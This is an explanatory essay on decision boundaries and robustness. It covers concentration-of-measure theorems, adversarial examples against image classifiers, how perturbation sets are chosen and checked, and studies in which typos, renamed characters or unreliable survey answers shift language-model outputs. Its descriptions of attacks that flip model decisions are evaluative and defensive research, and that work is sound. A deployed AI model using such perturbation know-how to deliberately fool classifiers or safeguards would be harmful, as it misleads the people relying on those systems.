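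The argument depends on continuity. Physicists generally expect a theory to be continuous, but Lamport concedes that no experiment of finite precision can confirm this. A program that compares two stored numbers largely avoids the problem, because computer memory holds only discrete values. A lending model with a stored score of 0.7999999 will therefore promptly refuse a loan that it would have approved at 0.8000000. The difficulty arises earlier, when a device converts a continuous measurement, such as a voltage, into a stored number.

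### How many inputs lie near a boundary

A borderline case that never comes up does no harm, so the share of inputs near a boundary matters more than whether there are any. That share can be small when each input is a single number. In the earlier example, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a single cut, a change of 0.02 could flip only 4% of them. When each input consists of thousands of numbers, the share can be close to 100%.

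The clearest example is an input made of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Small colour images of 32 by 32 pixels also consist of 3,072 numbers. Each number's square averages 1, so a typical input has a length of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. Now take any region that contains 1% of the probability, whatever its shape. It might be the set of inputs that a system gets wrong. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives the smallest share of inputs that can lie within distance $r$ of a region $A$:

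$$\Pr[\text{within } r \text{ of } A] \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\Pr[A]) + r\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. For a region with 1% of the probability, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, which gives these figures:

| Distance $r$ | Least share of inputs within $r$ of the region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |

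A change of length 3 is about 5% of the length of a typical input, but it is enough to move at least three quarters of all inputs into the region.

The region that is hardest to reach shows why. It contains every input whose first number is below $-2.33$, whatever the other 3,071 numbers are. To enter the region, an input only has to lower its first number, which is rarely more than 2 or 3 away from zero. Adding more numbers makes the input longer but doesn't move it further from the region. According to the theorem, any other region with the same probability has at least as many inputs close to it. Mathematicians call this effect *concentration of measure*.

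Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. All such images together form a cube with one dimension for each value. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw an image from that class at random. The probability that the classifier either gets the image wrong or flips under some change of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ is at least

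$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The exponent follows Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a misprint in the original statement. $U$ is the class's highest density, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1.

If a class is spread evenly over the cube, $U = 1$, and a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of images. By comparison, two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are typically about 23 apart. If the class is spread evenly over only a billionth of the cube, $U$ is a billion, but a change of length 2.6 is still enough for 96% of its images. To escape the bound, a class has to be concentrated in a fraction of the cube that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

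Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider all possible images of $n$ by $n$ pixels and any class that contains at most half of them (at most one class can be larger). They prove that less than a share $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in the class keep their classification under every change to $cn + 2$ pixels. For images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and $c = 1.5$, changing 1,502 of the million pixels is enough to flip the classification of about 98% of the images in the class.

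They also show that no general theorem can set a much stricter limit on robustness. Their example is a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with half the maximum. For a large share of the images in one of its classes, the decision stays the same even when a number of pixels proportional to $n$ change. This classifier is useless for recognizing anything, but it is about as robust as a classifier of all possible images can be.

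The theorem applies to human vision too. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels images on a screen and leaves those that look like random static unlabelled. The labelled images make up less than half of the total, so a small number of pixel changes must be enough to turn most of them into unlabelled ones. They compare this to line drawings, where a few dark pixels make a recognizable picture. But "most" here counts every possible image equally. Nearly all possible images look like static, and many of those that a person would label may contain only a faint trace of an object. The theorem can hold for these images and still imply little about an ordinary photograph of a dog.

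### Real images are less spread out

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether real images are spread out enough for such theorems to matter. They searched for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong while leaving as few other images as possible close to an error. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found a set containing 5.14% of the images. Adding every image within a Euclidean distance of 0.49 enlarged it only to 5.83%. If images filled the cube evenly, the enlarged set would contain at least 34% of them, according to the inequality behind Shafahi and colleagues' theorem.

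Mahloujifar and colleagues then compared this kind of limit with a network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The attacker could now change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The network got 13% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, and attacks raised this to 53%. The best arrangement of errors the team found had slightly more errors on unaltered images, but its error rate under attack would have been only 29%. On handwritten digits, where the attacker could make larger changes, the error rates under attack were much closer, at 11% for the network and 8% for the best arrangement. Concentration could therefore account for most of the remaining fragility on digits but little more than half of it on photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that Prescott and colleagues later strengthened this conclusion with a more accurate way of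 estimating concentration.

Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether a learning algorithm could find a classifier with such an arrangement of errors. But their result means the theorems are no reason to give up on more robust image classifiers.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the distances between classes. In four image datasets, the distance between pictures with different labels was much larger than the changes researchers usually allow. When classes are this well separated, there is a classifier that labels every picture in the data correctly and never flips within a distance $r$ of any of them. Its score changes slowly enough to stay on the correct side of the threshold throughout that distance, and its decision boundary runs through the empty space between classes. Repeatedly halving the line between a picture of a dog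 and a picture of a cat still leads to a boundary, which lies among blends of the two that no camera would produce.

These measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets, so a new picture could fall into one of the gaps. And even if a robust classifier exists, a learning algorithm may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm always learns to classify ordinary test cases without error. The available data may still be too limited to learn the robust classifier. So although people recognize objects accurately and robustly, a network may not be able to learn to do so from the usual number of examples.

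### Where trained networks put their boundaries

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied how the volume occupied by real images changes with resolution, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to sort by the program that made them. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box that would hold all its images. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average for the seed classes works out at roughly $10^{-1067}$ of the cube, and it shrank further as resolution rose. This makes $U$ so large that Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a probability below zero, so the formula rules nothing out. The volume estimates are rough because the researchers had to add tens of thousands of rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies of the images, but the margin is enormous.

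The networks became easier to fool at higher resolutions, although one might expect the opposite if concentration were the whole explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, many of them with defences against attack, at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. They measured the average squared change per pixel needed to flip 90% of the images that a network had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. They leave open whether this is due to the data's geometry or the networks' design.

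High resolution by itself doesn't force a classifier to become more fragile, so there is some reason to suspect the networks. You can build a classifier for large images by averaging neighbouring pixels to shrink each image, then passing the result to a classifier for small images. Averaging never increases the average squared change, so by this measure the new classifier is at least as hard to flip as the small-image one, though it may be less accurate because it ignores fine detail. Shafahi and colleagues similarly note that when images of digits are enlarged by repeating each pixel, the limits on robustness stay the same relative to the size of the image, although ordinary networks become easier to fool.

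Salvatore and colleagues investigated how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They define a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To draw a sample from it, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence until it passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples vary in. One of their two measures uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their main directions:

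$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and $D$ if it is the same in all $D$ directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the manifolds had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a class had about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by the other. The samples looked like noise, but the network confidently classified them as cats or trucks. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the manifolds had more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters.

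A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to have some part close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with ellipsoids placed at random in a cube of 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the maximum. They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had manifolds with fewer dimensions, further from random starting points. Even the most robust networks' manifolds had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Some of the samples were recognizable as a horse, dog or deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions.

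Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until these dimensions come down to those of human concepts. The evidence is a correlation whose two parts are not really independent. Each sample starts as noise, which varies in every direction, and the search stops as soon as confidence passes 90%. If the manifold is close to most noise images, the samples keep most of their original noise, so they will appear to have many dimensions. A high dimension and a short distance may then partly measure the same thing. It is still striking that a slight adjustment can turn almost any noise image into a confident "cat", because no theorem about borderline cases requires it.

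### Necessary and misplaced boundaries

An accurate system must have a decision boundary wherever a small change to the input changes the true answer. If a small change flips the decision but not the true answer, the boundary is in the wrong place, and a better system could have kept its answer.

A misplaced boundary can produce many borderline cases even if the system makes few errors. In the earlier example with inputs from 0 to 1, suppose a model follows the perfect rule, with its cut at 0.50, but wrongly answers "no" between 0.80 and 0.81. It is wrong on only 1% of inputs, but changes of up to 0.02 can now also flip its answer on any input between 0.78 and 0.83. That adds 5% of inputs to the 4% that are borderline under the perfect rule. The effect can be far greater when each input has thousands of numbers. In the Gaussian example, errors on 1% of inputs put at least three quarters of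 all inputs within a short distance of an error.

How much a better model can help depends on how many real cases lie near the true boundary. For clear photographs of dogs and cats, training could in principle move the model's boundary away from nearly every real case. But a lender with the best possible rule will still have some applicants within a few dollars of the cutoff.

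## Deciding which changes in measurements and images should not matter

Some flips near a boundary are faults and others are correct, so someone has to decide which changes belong in the perturbation set before counting the faults. People usually include a change either because the right decision is the same before and after it, or because the difference is too small for the measuring instrument or a person to detect.

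### Two grounds for ignoring a change

The first ground is closer to what people want from a robust system, and it can cover large changes. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone brightens it, and an applicant whose income rises from $90,000 to $120,000 may deserve the loan either way. But like the error-region definition, this ground requires knowing the right decision for every altered case, and a lender who already knew those decisions would have little need for the system.

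The second ground is easier to check, because you can measure the same thing twice and compare the readings. Suppose a lender asks applicants for their annual income twice, a week apart, and the differences between the two figures have a standard deviation of $1,400. If the two errors are independent and equally large on average, each figure has an error with a standard deviation of $1,400/\sqrt{2}$, or about $1,000. A perturbation set of $2,000 in either direction covers about 95% of the errors if they are normally distributed. Repeating the question doesn't reveal constant errors, such as when an applicant always overstates their income by $3,000.

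The two grounds can conflict near the true cutoff. If the lender wants to approve everyone who really earns $40,000 or more, applicants who earn $39,900 and $40,100 should get different decisions, but the lender's income figures are too rough to tell them apart. The $200 difference should matter on the first ground, because it changes the correct decision, but not on the second, because it is within the figures' margin of error. More accurate figures would help the lender more than a better system would.

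Undetectable differences also add up, as one-cent steps in income do. A perturbation set therefore has to limit the total change from the original input, not the size of each step.

### When people answer the same question differently

A person's answer to a question is also a measurement, and it can be a poor one. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied the question financial advisers ask about how much risk clients are willing to take with their investments. In a survey of US households, 3,712 people chose one of four answers, ranging from no financial risk to substantial risk, in 2007 and again in 2009. The second time, 41% chose a different answer, and 7.5% moved by at least two levels. In a smaller study in Basel and Berlin, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and 36% changed their rating by at least two points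 within six months.

The researchers then tested how such changes affect advice from seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They drew 800 households from the US survey and wrote two prompts for each. Both prompts gave the person's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007, but one contained the 2007 answer to the risk question and the other the 2009 answer. The models replied with the percentage of the client's financial assets to hold in stocks. Because a percentage can shift by any amount, unlike a choice among a few fixed outcomes, the researchers measured how far it moved instead of counting flips.

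The recommended share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points among the households whose answer had changed. When the researchers sent an identical prompt twice for 200 of the households, the advice moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' replies explains little of the swing. Three rewritten versions of the prompt produced swings of about the same size, so its wording explains little of it either.

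Advice was least stable for younger clients, with an average swing of 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also responded more strongly to those changes, partly because they kept older clients' share of stocks lower whatever the answer. When the answer was 0, the most cautious on the 0–10 scale, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of 100 test households, regardless of age or wealth.

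Bakshi and colleagues point out that any adviser who ties the portfolio closely to one unreliable answer will produce the same swings. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the models advise worse than people do.

### Discounting an unreliable answer

An adviser can reduce the swings by giving the answer less weight. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of measurement error, assumes that a stated answer $x$ is the person's true attitude plus random noise. The *reliability* $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, and the correlation between two rounds of answers estimates it. If $m$ is the average answer, the best linear estimate of the true attitude is

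$$\hat{t} = m + \rho\,(x - m)$$

With a mean of 5 and a reliability of 0.6, an answer of 7 gives an estimate of $5 + 0.6 \times 2 = 6.2$. If the same person answers 5 next year, the estimate falls to 5, so a 2-point change in the answer moves the estimate by only 1.2 points.

An adviser who also knows the client's age, income and so on can replace $m$ with the answer that people in similar circumstances typically give. The answer then deserves even less weight, because these facts already account for some of the real differences between people. If the facts predict a share $R^2$ of the variation in answers, the weight on the rest of the answer is

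$$\lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

In the US survey, $\rho$ was 0.47 and $R^2$ was 0.21, which gives a weight of 0.33. If the answer changes by one level, the estimate should therefore move by only a third of a level.

To judge whether the models overreact, we also need to estimate how strongly they would respond to a client's true attitude. The researchers did this by adding a line saying that answers to the risk question were very reliable. Without this line, five of the seven models responded almost exactly as strongly as with it, and the two Claude models responded somewhat less strongly. If the response with the line is the right response to a true attitude, the ordinary swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as they should have been. That assumption is hard to check, and the result also depends on how reliable the answers are. With a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than the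 researchers had seen for any single question of this kind, the swings would be 1.1 to 1.5 times as large as they should have been.

Discounting helps less with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an adviser offers a fund only to clients whose attitude is at least 6. Without a discount, the decision flips for a client who wavers between 5 and 6. With the discount from the first example, an answer of 6 counts as 5.6 and an answer of 7 as 6.2, so the decision flips instead for a client who wavers between 6 and 7. When everyone's answer shrinks towards the same mean, the clients stay in the same order and only the cutoff moves.

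### A changed answer or a changed mind

The formula treats every change of answer as noise, but some people do change their minds. The two rounds of the US survey came before and after the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, which gave many households a reason to become more cautious. The average answer barely moved, but real changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that noise accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in how answers changed, if the question's short-term reliability is between 0.57 and 0.68. On that estimate, the other 20% to 40% reflected real changes, and the advice should have changed with them.

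They first tried adding a warning to the prompt that the answer was unreliable and that about four in ten people choose a different answer after a couple of years. This cut the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models, but the models also moved clients towards a middling portfolio. They now advised people who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 22% of their assets in stocks, instead of 4%. The warning may correct careless answers, but it also overrules clients who meant what they said. Adding three questions about particular investments made the advice more cautious and cut the swings for some models, but for most models it reduced the differences between clients by about as much as it reduced the swings.

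Asking the client worked much better. For 200 of the households, the researchers wrote scripts in which the client's new answer was one level away from the previous one. When the adviser asked about the difference, the client said the new answer was a mistake in one script and that the change was deliberate in another.

| What the model received | Average swing after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, relative to the first row |
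|---|---|---|
| The new answer only | 33.5 points | 100% |
| The new answer and a warning | 17.8 points | 52% |
| The new answer, a question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning roughly halved both figures because it gave the models no way to tell a mistake from a change of mind. The question supplied that information. This is a best case, since the scripted clients replied clearly and the researchers told the models what to ask. Still, it shows why it is hard to fix a perturbation set for such answers in advance, because the same move from one level to the next can be an acceptable perturbation for one client and a real change for another, and the two answers alone don't show which.

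### The customary limit for images

Image researchers usually rely on the second ground and require a classifier to withstand changes that a person would hardly notice. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. For CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes, the customary perturbation set lets every one of these values move by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change $\delta$ is in the set if

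$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255. The total change can be large because every value can change at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with a limit of 8/255 per value, the largest permitted change has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74.

This set leaves out many changes that should not matter. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn dark values into light ones along every edge, which is far more than the limit allows, but the correct label stays the same.

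The set is also a poor description of what attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to care whether a pixel's value changes by 8 steps or 80.

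These are good reasons not to treat robustness at 8/255 as a measure of security. The limit is still useful for research because it is easy to state and lets teams compare results. And if a network's decision flips under a change that no one can see, its decision boundary is probably in the wrong place, whether or not an attacker would use such a change.

The limit applies to the total change from the original image, which is easy to get wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack program that ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the limit to each round separately. A value could have moved by about 16 steps after two rounds and by as many as 160 after 20, enough to obscure the picture with noise. The team that wrote the program had reported that a defence of Fort's failed almost completely, and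 later acknowledged the mistake. With the limit applied correctly, Fort measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% for a stronger version of the defence on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

### What the best image classifiers score

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow, although it is one of the simplest collections of photographs in use. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a 2018 network with a robust accuracy of 44% at 8/255, and by 2023 the best network had reached 71%. The leading method was *adversarial training*, in which a program alters the training images to fool the network, and the network learns to label them correctly.

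Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images, then fitted a formula to the loss, which measures how badly a network does on altered images. For training images of perfect quality, the formula is

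$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters on the right are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains. The researchers estimate that $E$ limits this method to a robust accuracy of about 90%, however much computing is used.

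Even reaching 90% would be impractical. They estimate it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their own largest network used a little over $10^{21}$. It labelled 73.71% of altered images correctly, almost 3 points more than the previous record, and 93.68% of unaltered ones. The 90% ceiling is extrapolated very far from one family of networks and one training method, so it doesn't limit what a different approach could achieve.

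Which network scored best in 2026 depends on the test. The RobustBench leaderboard still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, but 73.10% under a stronger attack, so it ranks second on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack with a different type of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their result was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

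The highest of these figures, 76.63%, comes from *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026). Their network doesn't use adversarial training. Its internal state starts from random values on each run, so they used a version of AutoAttack designed for randomized networks. They present the leaderboard's scores only as context. Randomness can make flips harder for an attack to find without making the decisions more stable, so the difference of 2 or 3 points isn't clearly an improvement.

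| Network | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | AutoAttack; no stronger attack on the leaderboard lowers it |
| MeanSparse | 73.10% | Stronger attack; 75.28% under AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | AutoAttack |
| Habibi and colleagues | 76.63% | AutoAttack for randomized networks |

Scores are much lower when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% and Habibi and colleagues report 50.44%, again with the different test.

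Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. A developer who adds changes to the perturbation set without good reason may therefore reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

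### What people see in the altered images

A score of 74% should be judged against human accuracy, which is below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which the attack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and then the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

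The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few of the labellers (the three people and the language model GPT-4) could still recognize the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the people's estimated score to 96.46%.

The 90% figure is rough. The labellers got only about 64% of the 2,629 altered images right, but they also made mistakes on the tiny originals, and this may account for a third of their errors. On the other hand, the attack searched for changes that would fool the network. A search for changes that fool people might have lowered their score further, so 90% does not measure people's own robust accuracy.

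Other experiments confirm that small changes can affect people. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that he had altered within 8/255, along with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. Two images are very little evidence of how often this happens.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that people can also mislabel larger photographs after changes with a small Euclidean length, even with extra time to look. Changes designed to fool a robust network misled people more often than changes designed to fool an ordinary one. This makes sense if an ordinary network flips under patterns that mean nothing to a person, while a robust one flips only when the image starts to look like something else. The customary limit may then become less suitable as networks improve,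 because a larger share of their remaining failures will be on images whose old label is doubtful.

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) used a more sensitive test. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although the picture showed something else. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. The bias was slight, and it doesn't mean that anyone would have labelled the picture "cat". Whether people can "tell the difference" therefore depends on the question they are asked. For choosing a perturbation set, the label people give is usually more relevant than whether they can detect any change.

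### When the perturbation set is too large

If a permitted change alters the right answer, a system that keeps its old answer passes the robustness test but is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this excessive invariance with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers commonly allowed much larger changes to digits than to photographs, letting each pixel move by up to 0.3 or 0.4 of the range from black to white.

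For each digit, their program tried small shifts and rotations to find the most similar training image of a different digit. It then made the first image look as much like the second as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

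| Permitted change | How the researchers made it | Share of images that became a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels by any amount (about 26 on average when successful) | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

One of the networks they tested had certificates for many individual test images. Together, these proved that it would label at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, as long as the original labels still applied. On 100 images altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original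 label on many images where that label had become wrong.

Networks trained to resist changes did worse on these images than ordinary networks. Among the digits that people relabelled after the program's changes of up to 0.4, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, and one robust network only 8%. Networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often.

An ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem because such a network can rely on features that work well on the test images. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and even fairly large changes to the image don't affect that number much. But a digit's shape is what makes it an 8, and someone can change the shape while keeping the number of bright pixels roughly the same.

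Reducing the limit doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a slightly rotated copy of a 3 is at distance 10 from the original, while a version altered into a 5 is at distance 6. Any limit that includes the rotated 3 also includes the 5, so it requires the network to call the 5 a 3. A limit below 6 excludes both, so it allows the network to change its answer when the 3 is only rotated.

A better measure of distance could put the rotated 3 closer to the original than the 5, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that is always correct is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, any two images of the same digit would be closer than either is to an image of another digit. You could then classify every new image correctly by keeping one example of each digit and choosing the nearest.

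This rules out a perfect perturbation set based on distance, unless one already has a perfect classifier, but a useful set is still possible. A developer can choose a distance limit small enough that changes within it almost never alter the right answer, then add rotations, shifts and other harmless changes separately. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with small rotations and shifts as well as pixel changes, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

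The digit experiment used a limit of 0.4, about 13 times the 8/255 limit for photographs, so it doesn't show that limits for photographs are equally bad. The best evidence for photographs comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' study, in which 727 of 10,000 images were invalid. This suggests that 8/255 is somewhat too large for CIFAR-10.

Networks can also keep their original answer after an image has changed so much that no label is clearly right. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs as heavily as he could without changing a network's correct label. When the changes had a Euclidean length of 16, about nine times the longest that the customary limit allows, the network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. A separately trained network recognized only about half of the images. In a pilot study, five people also did worse than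 the first network. Adversarial training offered no protection. The best answer for many of these images would be "cannot tell", which an ordinary classifier cannot give.

### Relabelling cases at the edge of the set

People can check a perturbation set directly by labelling cases that have undergone the largest permitted changes. A second robust network is not a good substitute for them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. The four networks in these pairs had to average 50% agreement with individual people, because each choice matched exactly one network in the pair. Another 17 robust networks, which had no part in making the images, provide a more informative comparison. They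 agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

To check a limit of 8/255 for a photo classifier, a developer could start by drawing, say, 300 test images at random and altering each one as much as the limit allows. Some changes should push the image towards another class, and some should come from an attack on a robust network, because random noise will hardly ever turn a cat into a dog. A person should make others by hand, since this raised the share of relabelled digits from 37% to 88% in the experiment with a limit of 0.4.

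Several people then label each image without seeing the original or the classifier's answer. They should see altered images mixed with unaltered ones and have "cannot tell" as an option. Borji's design for a larger study includes both features and never shows the same person two versions of one picture, because someone who has seen the clear version may recognize the other from memory.

The unaltered images show how often people disagree with the recorded labels even without the changes. If most people reject the recorded label for 2% of unaltered images and 9% of altered ones, the changes account for about 7 percentage points. The developer can compare this figure with the error rate acceptable for the application. Even if nobody rejects the label of any of the 300 altered images, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

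If too many labels change, the developer can reduce the limit or remove the affected images from the test. Removal is fair only if people also relabel the images on which the classifier was marked correct. Bartoldson and colleagues relabelled only the images that had fooled their network. If some of the other 7,371 had also stopped fitting their labels, the network got credit for keeping labels it should have changed.

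The same check works for loan applications. The lender can change the stated income by the full $2,000 and ask experienced loan officers to decide the altered applications without seeing the originals. They should decide some applications twice, because their own answers vary too. If their decisions hardly ever change, the lender can try $3,000.

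## Deciding when a rewording leaves the case the same

A lender can let a stated income vary by up to $2,000 because the difference between two incomes is easy to measure. Text has no equally useful measure. Adding "not" to "she has repaid the loan" reverses the meaning with a single word, while a whole letter can be translated into Spanish, changing nearly every word, and still mean the same thing. Any limit on the number of changed words that allows the translation also allows adding "not".

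Programs can also compare texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together. But the embeddings of "she has repaid the loan" and "she has not repaid the loan" are likely to be close, because the sentences are on the same subject and share almost all their words.

A perturbation set for text is usually a list of edits, such as typing errors, synonyms or a new layout, plus a check that each edited text still describes the same case. The check is necessary because an edit can be harmless in one text and change the meaning of another.

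### Comparing the correct answers

The most direct check is whether the correct answer is still the same, which is easy to tell in arithmetic. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) started with 677 school maths problems. They renamed the characters in 341 and changed how the numbers were written in the other 336, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". They discarded any problem that an edit had made ambiguous. Neither edit affects the correct answer, so a change from a right answer to a wrong one is clearly a fault.

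| Model | Right answers turned wrong by new names | Right answers turned wrong by rewritten numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These figures are shares of all the problems, including those the model initially got wrong, so the rates among problems it initially solved were even higher. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. But the models are small and old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

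*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of questions. It accepts an edit if the recorded correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. The edits include typing errors, split or merged words, stray spaces, quotation marks around the question, an added emotional phrase and paraphrases written by a language model.

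Three experts tested the four riskiest edits by comparing altered multiple-choice questions with their originals, 35 for each edit in each of six question sets. GPT-5 judged 100 questions for each combination of edit and set, or 2,400 in all, and found only five that had lost something essential. In the failures, the edit damaged a word or symbol the logic depended on, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. GPT-5 and the experts agreed on 94% of the questions they both judged.

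This is good evidence that the correct answers stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the questions were as easy to read as before. By default, the program gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error, and the experts had the original beside them when they judged the result. People who saw only the altered questions might have misread them more often.

The five quotation marks added before and after a question are a cleaner test, because nobody would think they could affect the answer. They reduced the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 43.5% to 21.9%. Larger models lost less. Typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, from 74.0% to 64.7%, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 74.4%. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by at most 0.4 points and GPT-5's by at most 5.7. Among six models with downloadable weights, a single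 type of edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

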